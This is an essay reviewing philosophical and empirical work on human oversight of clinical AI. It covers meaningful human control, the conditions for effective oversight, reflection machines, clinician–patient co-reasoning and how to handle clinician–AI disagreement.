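A clinical AI system can be ethical without a clinician checking every output. Retinal screening software can be accurate enough, and its errors mild enough, for a clinic to use it responsibly without a doctor reading each image. If the clinic also has specialists to treat the patients the software identifies, the lack of a doctor's check does not make the software unethical. The same could become true of software that prescribes acne treatment, though Utah does not yet have the evidence to show it.

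A weaker rule would require a clinician for every patient, but not for every output. Most systems in use fit this rule. People who have retinal screening usually have a doctor who treats their diabetes, and Doctronic's patients must see a physician at regular intervals. The rule makes sense when treatment is dangerous or the right choice depends on what the patient values. As a necessary condition, though, it would forbid a useful malaria test in a village with no clinician, or an app that recommends a cream patients could buy on their own. Patients need some way to get help when a treatment goes wrong, and in a place without doctors this may be a nurse or a telephone line.

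The requirement for people to control each deployment is much harder to give up. Every argument for removing the clinician assumes that somebody has measured the system's errors, decided that they are tolerable for this use and kept the power to stop it. A program that matches specialists today may become less accurate when the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. Julian Savulescu, who with his co-authors would remove the radiologist from spine scans, told Duke-NUS, a medical school in Singapore, that "we need to be assessing how AI is performing over time", including how it distributes benefits and burdens. Utah's office can cancel Doctronic's agreement at any time and receives monthly reports that could give it a reason to do so.

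Formal authority over a system would not be enough. The hospitals that installed the Epic Sepsis Model could have switched it off, but without an independent evaluation they could not tell how badly it performed.

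## What must a person be able to do for oversight to count?

A clinician with an override button, like the hospitals that used the Epic Sepsis Model, may have authority over a system without knowing enough to use that authority well. Some philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists respond by making the requirement for a human stricter. They argue that the person must have effective control, which takes more than being present and free to reject an output.

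### Tracking and tracing

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. Many governments and campaigners agreed that people should keep such control over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one, which they hoped would also apply to other technologies. They point out that someone whose whole task is to press a button when a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little.

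Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see someone in trouble on the street, know that he ought to help, and still be unable to leave the house. His behaviour does not respond to a reason he accepts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for controlling it.

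The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A good record so far does not prove that a system meets this condition. One program trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing whether a system meets the condition requires asking what it would do if the facts were different.

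Consider the hospital risk score that used past spending to represent need. The hospital's reason for giving a patient extra care is that she needs it, so the score tracks this reason only if two statements are true:

1. If a patient needed extra care, the score would select her.
2. If she did not need it, the score would not select her.

The first statement is false for the patient who struggled to get appointments. If her heart disease got worse and she still could not see a specialist, her spending would stay at $6,000 and her score would not change. The second statement is false for a patient who has fully recovered from an expensive operation. No score is right about everyone, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people must decide how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. But this score is predictably wrong for patients who have trouble getting care. A doctor who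 can override the score is also part of the process, but she can correct it only for patients whose illness she notices.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and how it may affect people. The same person must also be able to see that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

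Suppose the developers of the risk score know it predicts spending, but assume the hospital will judge whether that is suitable. The hospital's manager knows she will have to answer for who gets a place, but believes the score measures illness. The doctors see only a number. Together, these people know everything that matters, but none satisfies the condition alone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between programmers and military commanders, and conclude that it creates a responsibility gap. The hospital could close the gap by appointing a manager who knows what the score predicts, has seen its results for different groups and accepts responsibility for using it.

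That manager would not have to look at any individual patient's score. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think control always requires someone to approve each action just before it happens. Their account is therefore looser than the human-in-the-loop requirement in one way, since retinal screening software that works without a doctor's reading could satisfy it, but stricter in another, since a score that a doctor reviews every time could fail.

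They also don't claim that a system under meaningful human control is ethical. The spending score might track the reasons of an insurer that cared only about future costs quite well. But the condition refers to the *relevant* reasons, and someone has to make a moral judgement about which reasons those are. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the aim of such control as avoiding responsibility gaps. A hospital could do this with a poor tool, as long as somebody knowingly took responsibility for it.

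### Four conditions for effective oversight

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) start from a different aim, reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A clinician can have the formal authority to override a system and still lack any of the four.

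**Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues contrast it with "pseudo-options", which only seem to give a person influence, such as a stop button that does not work. Suppose the endocrinologist rejects the thyroid tool's warning, but the software has already booked the biopsy and her rejection does not cancel it. She has then changed little except the record. But an option can be unattractive and still be real. If her rejection did cancel the biopsy but required filling in a long form, she would have causal power and also a reason not to use it.

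**Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and act on it. The knowledge need not be perfect. A ward doctor may understand what a high score for kidney failure means and be free to ignore it, but not know that the program used a blood result from last year. Sterz and colleagues note that the AI Act's article on oversight mentions interpreting a system's output but not its input.

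**Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can take it away, and so can a job dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. A radiologist who has just confirmed 200 normal chest X-rays may have the skill to spot a tumour on the next one and a button for reporting it, but no longer be able to concentrate on the image. Redesigning the job, such as by giving her more varied work and feedback on her decisions, will probably help more than telling her to be more careful.

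To have **fitting intentions**, an overseer must want to reduce risks while giving other interests their due weight. A doctor who also has to free beds has a reason to accept a program's advice that a patient is well enough to go home. Making clinicians explain their decisions may encourage them to pay attention. But Sterz and colleagues warn that if clinicians have to write a report only when they override the software, they may stop overriding it.

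Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the risk, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. This makes it harder for a hospital to blame its staff. Even if hospital policy gave the radiologist the final decision, she was not morally responsible for missing the tumour if the rota left her unable to concentrate, though the people who wrote the rota may have been.

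### Five requirements that protect clinical judgement

*Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* gives the treating clinician a larger role. It draws on Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma's idea that medicine has an internal morality, meaning that its ethical standards follow from its own purpose, the good of the sick person. Pellegrino thought a clinician must answer three questions: what can be wrong, what can be done, and what should be done for this patient. According to the article, AI can help with the first two, but answering the third takes practical wisdom and a relationship with the patient. The article's five requirements are meant to protect the clinician's ability to answer that third question.

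| Requirement | What it protects | An arrangement that would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| Primacy of clinical judgement | The decision itself | A risk score determines the treatment and the doctor can only confirm it |
| Prohibition of forced automation | Room to deliberate | Software moves to the next scan when the radiologist agrees, but demands a written reason when she disagrees |
| Traceability and explainability | The clinician's knowledge of the output's limits | A prediction assumes that the patient will take every dose, and nobody tells the doctor |
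| Transparency towards patients | The patient's part in the decision | Nobody tells the patient that software helped to choose her treatment |
| Retaining clinical authority | The choice of tools | A hospital makes a doctor use a tool that she thinks is unsuitable for this patient |

The prohibition of forced automation usefully supplements the AI Act, which requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* argues that awareness gives little protection when accepting the output is always the easiest step, and that disagreeing should be as easy as agreeing. A hospital could arrange this with fairly little effort by asking for a reason in both cases or in neither.

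The last two requirements are less compatible. Hospitals may decide which tools to buy, but the clinician chooses among them for each patient, and according to the article, a patient's right to refuse treatment does not include a right to limit that choice. A patient would therefore learn that her doctor was using AI but have no right to stop it.

According to the article, when a requirement conflicts with efficiency or technical performance, whatever undermines the clinician's moral agency must give way. This is hard to accept if the tool is more accurate than the clinician. The article recognises a duty to use a tool that reduces errors, but not to defer to it. Yet in several of the experiments on overriding, doctors with the final say were less accurate than the software alone, so a rule that protects their judgement would also allow more errors. One possible reply is that an accurate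 prediction still leaves open what should be done for the patient. That is convincing for a choice between two cancer treatments, but much less so for deciding whether a scan shows a haemorrhage.

Unlike Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions, these requirements also place a clinician in every encounter. Retinal screening software that sends patients home without a doctor's judgement would apparently violate the first requirement, even if its managers understood the software well. Two people can therefore both demand meaningful human control and still disagree about whether a clinic may use the same software.

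### How much explanation an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues treat explanations of an AI system's output as one way to improve epistemic access, not as a separate condition. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* requires explainability but adjusts the requirement to the tool. For image-reading software, often the least transparent kind, the clinician should at least know how well it performed in validation, how it tends to fail and what kinds of people its training data came from. For a risk score, she should know which variables it estimates and whether the result describes this patient or an average one. For a program that summarises consultations, she should know what it may have left out.

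Most of this is general information about the tool, which a hospital could provide without explaining any single output. That may be an advantage, since explanations of individual outputs have had mixed results in experiments. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which clinicians tended to accept an AI's agreement with their first opinion uncritically. This led to false confirmation in an estimated 5 to 30 per cent of decisions, and explanations did not meaningfully reduce the problem.

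Explanations may be more useful to people who work further from the patient, such as developers. A developer who learns that a program recognises wolves by the snow behind them can collect better photographs and retrain it. A doctor may not notice that a program has diagnosed pneumonia from an irrelevant feature, and if she does, she can only reject that diagnosis. Oversight therefore requires somebody to understand how the system reaches its results, but that person need not be the doctor treating the patient.

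### Control that depends on the type of system

Braun, Hummel and colleagues argue in *Towards meaningful human control. Using artificial intelligence in clinical decision making* that general principles are not enough because systems contribute to clinical decisions in different ways. They distinguish conventional tools, which assist a clinician much as a stethoscope does, from more integrated, partly autonomous systems and from fully automated ones. The type of system affects what trustworthiness, transparency, agency and responsibility require.

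The thyroid clinic could use any of the three. With a conventional tool, the endocrinologist sees a warning and weighs it against the scan, so control depends mostly on her. An integrated system might fetch old test results and write "suspicious nodule" in the patient's record. Other doctors will read that record, so she would need to be able to correct it as well as reject the warning. If a fully automated system booked the biopsy itself, she might learn of the decision only afterwards. People would have to exercise most of their control earlier, when designing the system and choosing which patients it could handle.

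Braun and colleagues also argue that whether pressure to follow a system undermines control depends partly on how strong the evidence is that relying on it serves patients better than the alternatives. Even if the evidence is strong, they say, people, especially the clinician and patient, should deliberate about the remaining risks. This is more flexible than the five requirements. A hospital could expect its doctors to follow a well-tested tool in most cases without necessarily depriving them of control, provided they could still discuss the exceptions.

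### Reflection machines and other designs

Some researchers have tried to design software that makes these conditions easier to meet. In *Reflection Machines*, Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues worry that clinicians may end up "under" the loop, giving formal approval without real thought. They propose a second program, a reflection machine, that questions the clinician's decision instead of recommending one.

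Their example is a 40-year-old man who has had low back pain for more than a year. He takes morphine and cannot work. After he walks 500 metres, the pain spreads to both legs, but the leg pain goes away when he rests. He also tends to lean forward. A decision support tool that a Dutch clinic uses for chronic back pain puts his chance of benefiting from surgery at 28 per cent. The surgeon sends him to a programme of physical and psychological treatment, but the pain persists. Eventually a physiotherapist suspects spinal stenosis, and an MRI scan confirms it. Three months after an operation, his symptoms have gone.

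A reflection machine might have raised the physiotherapist's question sooner. Haselager and colleagues want it to look for the weakest evidence for the clinician's decision, the strongest evidence for an alternative, and missing evidence that could change the recommendation. It could have asked the surgeon how he explained leg pain that came on with walking and went away with rest, or pointed out that nobody had ordered an MRI. The surgeon already had the power to reject the tool's prediction, but the question would have improved his epistemic access.

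The back-pain version was still hypothetical when Haselager and colleagues described it, although researchers had built a first technical prototype. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making*, later classified the questions such a program might ask in a clinic. They discussed the classification briefly with two medical and three educational researchers. Those discussions can suggest whether the questions seem relevant, but they can't show whether the questions help doctors catch errors.

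Tests of related designs are moderately encouraging. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several ways of presenting AI advice and found that questions from the AI and written explanations were among the best at reducing over-reliance when the advice was wrong. *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) reviews studies of cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves before they accept an AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues found that it reduced over-reliance on average, but mostly among people who enjoy demanding thought. De Jong and colleagues found that participants engaged with it when they felt able to work out the answer and otherwise relied on the AI. If doctors behave the same way, the questions will help least with cases they can't work out themselves. Professionals may also ignore questions they find unnecessary.

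More reflection does not guarantee better decisions. Suppose a tool is right about 950 of 1,000 patients. Without a reflection machine, the doctor corrects 10 of the tool's 50 errors and wrongly overturns 19 correct outputs, so 941 patients get the right result. Now suppose a reflection machine questions her after every decision, which makes her twice as likely to overrule the tool. She corrects 20 errors but overturns 38 correct outputs, so 932 patients get the right result, nine fewer than before. To improve her decisions, the machine would have to make her doubt wrong outputs much more than right ones, perhaps by asking questions only when the evidence conflicts.

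Sterz and colleagues describe a design that does something similar by giving the person fewer cases. The software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, the software acts on it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. For certain tasks, people and software together were more accurate when the person could choose only from the set. In a hospital, this would let a doctor spend her time on the difficult cases, but it would take her out of the loop for the others and stop her from choosing an answer the software had excluded. The design could therefore reduce errors but violate the primacy of clinical judgement.

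### A ban or a fiction?

The main objection to all these conditions is that ordinary clinics may be unable to meet them. Suppose a hospital's software sends one doctor 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift. If a proper check of each takes three minutes, checking them all would take 12 hours. If the hospital enforces the conditions strictly, it has to switch the software off. If it doesn't, the doctor will click through alerts she hasn't properly checked, and the hospital will record that she reviewed them. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge a related irony that critics have pointed out, which is that developers often build AI to overcome the imperfections of human experts, and those experts then have to oversee it.

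Sterz and colleagues reply that effectiveness comes in degrees and depends on the context. An overseer has to be effective enough for the system's risks, so a program that suggests follow-up dates needs less oversight than one that adjusts insulin. A hospital can also change the task to suit the person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest giving self-driving cars their own lanes, so that they never encounter the cyclists they cannot handle. The hospital could likewise restrict its software to the patients for whom it works best. If that left 40 alerts, the doctor could check them in two hours.

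A weakness of this reply is that Sterz and colleagues don't say how much effectiveness is enough. A hospital under pressure could keep lowering the standard until its existing practice met it, and oversight would again be a fiction. The hospital could guard against this by setting the standard in advance and testing whether staff meet it. Staff could work through a realistic simulated shift with known errors, and the hospital could count how many errors they caught and how many correct outputs they overturned. Sterz and colleagues note that critics already want evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone requires them to.

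If the staff failed the test, the hospital could no longer count their review as a safeguard. This would amount to a ban on the software only if every clinical AI system needed such a review to be ethical. Otherwise, the hospital would have to show that the software was acceptable without it.

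## How should clinician and patient reason with an AI recommendation?

A doctor may have the power, knowledge and concentration to oversee an AI system and still not know how to decide whether to follow its recommendation. Most accounts of human control focus on the doctor, although the patient has more at stake. In *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, Salloch and Eriksen (2024) address both problems by proposing co-reasoning, in which doctor and patient interpret and question the system's output together, each contributing knowledge.

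### The trouble with weighing principles

Guidelines on ethical AI are usually lists of principles. AI4People's list, for example, has beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (understanding how a system works and knowing who answers for it). When two principles conflict, the usual advice is to weigh or balance them.

Salloch and Eriksen complain that this advice gives no guidance. Suppose a hospital must choose between two tools for reading chest X-rays. One is right 95 per cent of the time but gives no explanations, and the other is right 90 per cent of the time and explains each result. To weigh accuracy against explainability, the hospital would need to know how many percentage points an explanation is worth. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose work the proposal draws on, denies that any such measure exists. A standard answer in medical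 ethics is that balancing takes practical wisdom, which is true but doesn't help the hospital choose.

### Reasoners as fellow workers

O'Neill develops an idea from Kant, who compared reason to the way free citizens reach agreement when none of them can dictate to the others. The citizens start with different views and may not agree, but they become "fellow workers" if they listen to one another, try to see the question as others see it and look for the point of what others contribute. A claim that rests only on someone's power or position is not a reason in this sense. An endocrinologist who tells her patient only that the computer has flagged a nodule gives him nothing to assess. If she says that the nodule has an irregular edge, he can ask whether it looked the same on last year's scan.

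In ordinary shared decision-making, the doctor contributes evidence and the patient contributes preferences. Salloch and Eriksen think this undervalues patients, who also have knowledge and can notice weak reasoning even without medical expertise. *Promoting Responsible Use of AI in African Healthcare* treats their proposal and McDougall's argument about patients' values as ways to restore patients' autonomy. Salloch and Eriksen would welcome that effect, but their main claim is that doctors reason better when patients take part.

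### What a patient can contribute

A patient's questions might reduce a doctor's automation bias. Salloch and Eriksen cite research showing that people think more carefully when they know they will have to give reasons but don't know exactly which kind. A doctor who may have to tell a patient why she agrees with the software therefore has an incentive to consult her own judgement. Warning doctors about the bias hasn't helped much, and neither has making users more accountable. Letting people experience a system's failures helped somewhat, but mostly with the kind of recommendation that had failed. Salloch and Eriksen would combine the patient's questions with a screen that shows the relevant data beside the recommendation, so that the doctor can check it.

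The idea is plausible, but they cite no trial of it, and one of the remedies that failed was also a form of accountability. A hurried doctor could answer the patient by repeating the software's explanation, which the patient could mistake for an independent justification.

Patients may also know facts that the software lacks. One of the article's examples is software that predicts whether a patient will misuse opioids, strong painkillers such as morphine. A doctor who sees a high score may refuse pain relief to a patient who needs it. Suppose the software scores 1,000 patients, 50 of whom will misuse the drug, and flags 40 of them and 190 others. Only 40 of the 230 flagged patients, about 17 per cent, will misuse it. A doctor who disbelieved everyone with a high score would be wrong about the other 190. Salloch and Eriksen call this danger epistemic injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's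 term for wronging people as knowers, and warn that it could worsen existing social inequalities.

A patient whose record suggests opioid misuse may be able to explain why it looks suspicious. She may, for example, have prescriptions from three doctors because she moved house between two operations. Unlike a preference, this explanation is a factual claim that the doctor can check with the other clinics. Treating the patient as a knower can't mean believing everything she says, since someone who does misuse opioids has a reason to deny it.

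Patients can also correct mistaken beliefs about patients. Salloch and Eriksen quote a clinician who, after trying a tool for shared decision-making, doubted that patients could grasp uncertainty. They point out that this is a factual claim, to be tested by talking to patients.

### Integrating principles

O'Neill proposes integrating principles rather than weighing them against each other. This means trying to satisfy all the relevant principles at once and using each to work out what the others require. Doing very well by one principle does not excuse failing another, so a hospital cannot make up for poor treatment by obtaining consent scrupulously.

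She compares integration to solving equations. If *x* + *y* = 10, then *x* could be any number, but if *x* − *y* = 2 as well, *x* must be 6 and *y* must be 4. Similarly, a duty to explain a result could require almost anything until the doctor knows who needs the explanation, how accurate the tool must be and how soon the patient needs treatment.

Salloch and Eriksen apply this to the supposed conflict between accuracy and explainability. In one study, patients cared less about explanations of medical AI than professionals often assume, especially when they weighed explanations against accuracy. Salloch and Eriksen reply that this comparison works only if an explanation is the same thing in every setting. A patient may need to know only that the software finds patterns in data, that experts classified those data, or that the designers adjusted it to avoid missing cases. On this view, explainability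 is still as important, but its meaning has changed. They say something similar about a surgeon who performs an urgent operation on an unconscious patient. She recognises the limits of informed consent, because the concerns behind it do not arise in the usual way, rather than deciding that consent matters less than survival.

The argument works well for the unconscious patient, but it resolves the other conflict too easily. Salloch and Eriksen count an explanation to a patient as successful if it establishes trust, and a misleading explanation may establish more trust than an honest one. If a patient asks why the thyroid tool flagged his nodule, telling him that experts classified the training data does not answer his question.

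In his Oxford doctoral thesis, *Black-box AI in Medicine*, Mishra argues that doctors can rely on AI sensibly, share decisions with patients and remain accountable without explanations of the software's reasoning, and that requiring software to be understandable may make it less accurate. His position and Salloch and Eriksen's could lead to similar consultations, in which the doctor justifies using the tool by its record with similar patients. But Mishra openly does without explanations of the software's reasoning, while Salloch and Eriksen partly redefine what counts as an explanation.

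Salloch and Eriksen concede that integration sometimes fails. Doctors and managers may want a fast, reliable system that patients can't follow, and the patients then lose something real. Salloch and Eriksen want representative bodies that include patients to deliberate about such trade-offs. The hospital with two X-ray tools may therefore still have to choose between accuracy and explanation, but more of the people affected would take part in the discussion.

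They also consider the objection that co-reasoning burdens patients with responsibility. They reply, following the philosopher Gary Watson, that being answerable differs from being accountable. An answerable patient can expect the doctor to ask for her reasons, but she will not face penalties if the decision turns out badly. Their answer to the charge of vagueness is weaker, because they leave open how hospitals should organise co-reasoning on the grounds that it depends on the patients and the kind of treatment.

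### Doctors and designers together

Torbjørn Gundersen and Kristine Bærøe had earlier compared four ways of making medical AI ethical, in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*.

| Model | Who makes the AI ethical | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | Doctors, who treat its output like any other medical evidence | Doctors can't undo what went wrong during development |
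| Ethical design | Designers, who build in values such as fairness and privacy | Designers fix the meaning of these values far from the patient |
| Collaborative | Doctors, designers and ethicists, during both design and use | Experts alone should not decide about technology that transforms medicine |
| Public deliberation | The general public and policymakers as well as the experts | It needs a more definite form of organisation |

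Like the override view, the ordinary evidence model leaves the ethics of the system to the doctor who uses it. Gundersen and Bærøe object that if developers violated patients' privacy to get their training data, no doctor can put that right by using the software carefully.

One way to judge a clinical AI model is by whether it lets doctors meet their four duties in shared decision-making. A doctor must understand the patient's condition and the possible treatments, have grounds to trust the evidence, understand the benefits and risks, and discuss all this with the patient in terms the patient can follow. An opaque model can interfere with all four duties.

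Gundersen and Bærøe prefer the collaborative model for most medical AI. In this model, doctors tell designers how accurate a tool needs to be and how to balance false alarms against missed cases, and designers explain what the output means. For example, if a program's probabilities are sound, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 70 per cent probability of pneumonia should not have it. Doctors later report how the tool has affected care. They think public deliberation is necessary for technology that greatly reduces contact between doctors and patients, because compassion and a sense of injustice often arise from such contact.

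In this collaboration, doctors mostly speak for patients, drawing on what they have learned in consultations. Salloch and Eriksen would include patients directly, because neither doctors nor patients can judge alone whether a tool suits their consultations.

### Commentaries on the proposal

Some commentators on the article, writing in the *American Journal of Bioethics* in September 2024, would start the reasoning long before a consultation. Stephen Guth makes co-reasoning a goal for the designers of medical algorithms, and Danielle Pacia and colleagues call for it in diverse teams early in an AI system's life. Patients who join a project early can object that a thyroid tool should offer more than a biopsy or another scan, instead of only being able to decline both when they first see the tool in the clinic.

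Zachary Griffen and Kellie Owens propose moving from a human in the loop to a participatory system of governance. Stanford Health Care has tried something similar. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance* that American healthcare organisations largely exclude patients from AI governance, but that involving them at Stanford has been feasible and valuable despite the technical difficulties. Stanford FSI's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* adds that, after a year, patients with long experience of the hospital could point out problems in the clinical routines where it was using AI, without delaying the assessments. These reports are encouraging, but they come from people involved in the programme, and patients who know a hospital well may know little about what keeps other people away from it.

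In *What are patients doing in the loop?*, Herrmann (2024) looks at patients as fellow workers in the everyday use of medical AI. In everyday use, patients can check the facts about themselves, which designers never have the chance to do. For example, if a program predicts kidney failure from a year-old blood result, the patient may remember having another test last week.

Søren Holm and Thomas Ploug emphasise how unequal clinician and patient are as reasoners, comparing doctors with car mechanics, who know far more about engines than most of us do. The comparison is fair for interpreting a scan, but patients still know when their symptoms started and can ask why they need a treatment.

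Some patients can't take part in this reasoning. *Co-Reasoning in Context* (2024), by Lang, Smith and Meghan Hurley, considers collaboration in critical care, where many patients are unconscious or too ill to talk. The bioethicist David Wendler told the medical journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that, according to estimates, someone other than the patient makes more than 75 per cent of end-of-life decisions. He also estimates that only about 20 per cent of people have chosen who should decide for them. For the rest, the next of kin usually decides, and must try to choose as the patient would have.

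*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) discusses programs that would predict an incapacitated patient's choices, an idea that Wendler and Annette Rid first proposed using data about the wider population. Such a program might supply the preferences that shared decision-making requires. But unlike the program, a relative who is bad at guessing what the patient would want could still ask the doctor why she trusts another program's advice, or mention that the patient stopped taking his tablets last month.

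*Some Extensions of the Loop*, the original authors' reply, appeared that December. The title fits because many of the commentators wanted to involve more people at more stages.

### When the doctor and the software disagree

If the doctor and the software disagree, the patient has two opinions but can question only the doctor. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) describes a hypothetical 75-year-old who arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in one of the lung's minor arteries. An untreated embolism can kill, but small ones may not always need treatment. Anticoagulants, which stop clots from growing, can cause bleeding, and this patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. An imaginary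 program called PE-TER, which performs about as well as doctors, recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. The patient's doctor, Dr Parker, would give no drugs and monitor the patient closely.

Some philosophers would expect Dr Parker to defer to the program. Pozzi and colleagues cite Bjerring and Busch (2021), who argue that a doctor who meets her epistemic obligations will adopt the verdict of a superior AI system, although they worry that this would make medicine less patient-centred. Grote and Berens (2020) consider a dermatologist and an algorithm that classify a skin lesion differently with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't easily tell how much weight to give the algorithm's result without knowing how the algorithm reached it. Grote and Berens say deferring may still seem reasonable, because the algorithm's developers probably trained it on several experts' opinions. But Salloch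 and Eriksen cite the same article for the worry that such systems may blur doctors' justification for their decisions.

Pozzi and colleagues object that Dr Parker has evidence PE-TER lacks, because she has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about earlier bad experiences with anticoagulants. They also think that researchers often exaggerate how well AI performs against doctors. That may be true, but in several of the experiments on overriding, the software alone performed better than doctors who had the final say. A better reason not to defer here is that no test can show whether a patient should accept a risk of bleeding to reduce the risk from a clot, whereas a biopsy can show whether a skin lesion is cancerous.

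Laws and guidelines that let doctors overrule AI do not help Dr Parker much either, because they don't specify when she should do so. Pozzi and colleagues warn that overruling a machine can do harm. They cite a 2015 rollercoaster crash at the Alton Towers theme park, where five people were seriously injured after staff overruled a computerised safety system, but acknowledge that similar medical incidents are not documented. They also suggest that Dr Parker could respond to PE-TER by choosing a short course of anticoagulants, and doubt that a power to overrule would allow this. That seems unfair, since a doctor who may reject a recommendation may presumably also adopt part of it. The objection applies better to software that only lets her accept or reject a recommendation.

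Kempt and Nagel (2022) propose a "rule of disagreement", under which a doctor must get a second doctor's opinion if an autonomous diagnostic system contradicts her diagnosis. Two doctors can exchange reasons and share responsibility as equals, which Kempt and Nagel think a doctor and a machine cannot do. The rule saves effort by involving a second doctor only when the first doctor and the system disagree, but it misses errors that they share.

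Suppose a doctor and a program each misdiagnose 100 of 1,000 patients. They make the same mistake about 60 patients, and each is wrong alone about another 40, so they disagree about 80. A second doctor who reviewed only those disagreements could correct at most 40 of the first doctor's mistakes and would never see the 60 shared ones. Pozzi and colleagues likewise reject the assumption that agreement is unproblematic. They add that Dr Parker's patient may not have time to wait for a second opinion, and that the second doctor might recommend yet another treatment. Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2023) share their concern that debates about disagreement oversimplify medicine, but reach different conclusions.

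### Disagreement without opponents

Pozzi and colleagues think all three approaches mistakenly treat the doctor and the software as opponents, one of whom must be the authority. By the definition they use, an authority gives people a reason to disregard their other evidence. Neither PE-TER nor Dr Parker should have that status, because each may have detected something the other missed. Their disagreement may reflect real uncertainty, and Dr Parker's response should depend on its cause. The table applies Pozzi and colleagues' distinctions between causes to her patient and suggests a response to each.

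| Source of disagreement | In Dr Parker's case | Possible next step |
|---|---|---|
| Different evidence | PE-TER may rely mainly on the scan, while Dr Parker has examined the patient | Find out which information PE-TER used |
| Different weight for the same evidence | The earlier bleeding may count for more with Dr Parker | Estimate this patient's risks from the clot and from bleeding |
| Different values | PE-TER's advice guards against a clot and Dr Parker's against a bleed | Ask the patient which risk is harder to accept |

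When Dr Parker disagrees with PE-TER's recommendation over values, she cannot settle the matter alone and needs to reason with the patient. She should also tell the patient that the software recommended something else, because otherwise the patient may think her plan is the only reasonable one.

The suggested compromise is less convincing. Lying between the two recommendations doesn't make a short course of anticoagulants safer. It may be too little treatment if the clot is dangerous, and it risks bleeding without benefit if the clot is harmless. Pozzi and colleagues also describe PE-TER as comparing this patient with others who are stable and generally healthy, which is odd for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding. If Dr Parker discovered that, she would have found a fault in the software, and compromising would let that fault affect the treatment.

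They conclude that medicine should not have a standard protocol for every disagreement. This is sensible for a treatment choice as open as Dr Parker's. But when a task has an answer that can be checked later, such as finding a haemorrhage on a scan, a hospital can measure who is usually right when doctors and software disagree. A doctor working alone at night would benefit from a rule based on those results.

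### A good consultation with a bad system

Co-reasoning is mainly a standard for how people use a system, so they can meet it even when the system is bad. Suppose a doctor discusses the spending-based risk score with the patient who struggled to get appointments. The patient could explain why her care cost so little, giving the doctor a reason to question the score. But this would not correct anyone else's score, and people who can't get appointments are the least likely to have this conversation.

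A clinical AI system may also be ethical without co-reasoning. In their commentary, Michael Abramoff and Danton Char ask what to do with physicians when an autonomous system produces better outcomes for patients. Retinal screening software can recommend that a patient come back in a year without a doctor discussing the result with her. She should have someone to ask if she is worried, but giving her an accurate result isn't unethical just because nobody interpreted it with her.

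Even when a doctor is available, reasoning through an AI recommendation with the patient takes time. If it added five minutes to each of 24 consultations a day, the doctor would need two more hours. A hospital would probably have to reserve these discussions for decisions where the patient's knowledge or values could change the outcome.

Salloch and Eriksen can fairly reply that they meant co-reasoning to extend beyond the consultation, since they also want doctors and patients to report what they learn to designers. If several patients said their risk scores were low because they had lacked appointments, and the hospital recorded this, an analyst might begin to suspect that the score was flawed. Confirming this would still require data on patients who had never discussed a score with anyone.

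## What other tests of an ethical clinical AI system have been proposed?

Several proposed tests of an ethical clinical AI system require the kind of data a hospital would need to confirm that its risk score was flawed. They assess the software, or the institution that uses it, rather than the person who reviews each output. A system could fail them even with an excellent clinician in the loop, and could pass some of them with no human in the loop.

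### Proven benefit

The simplest proposed test is whether patients do better with the system than without it. The philosopher Alex John London defended a version of this test in 2019, in reply to critics who wanted medical software to explain its results even if that made it less accurate.

London argues that medicine rarely has the complete knowledge of causes that would make the demand for explanations seem reasonable. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will bear a load, but doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Doctors have also trusted explanations that turned out to be false. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed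 they were wrong. London concludes that in medicine, careful evidence that something works matters more than an account of why it should. He calls it "a lethal prejudice" to always prefer simpler, less accurate software.

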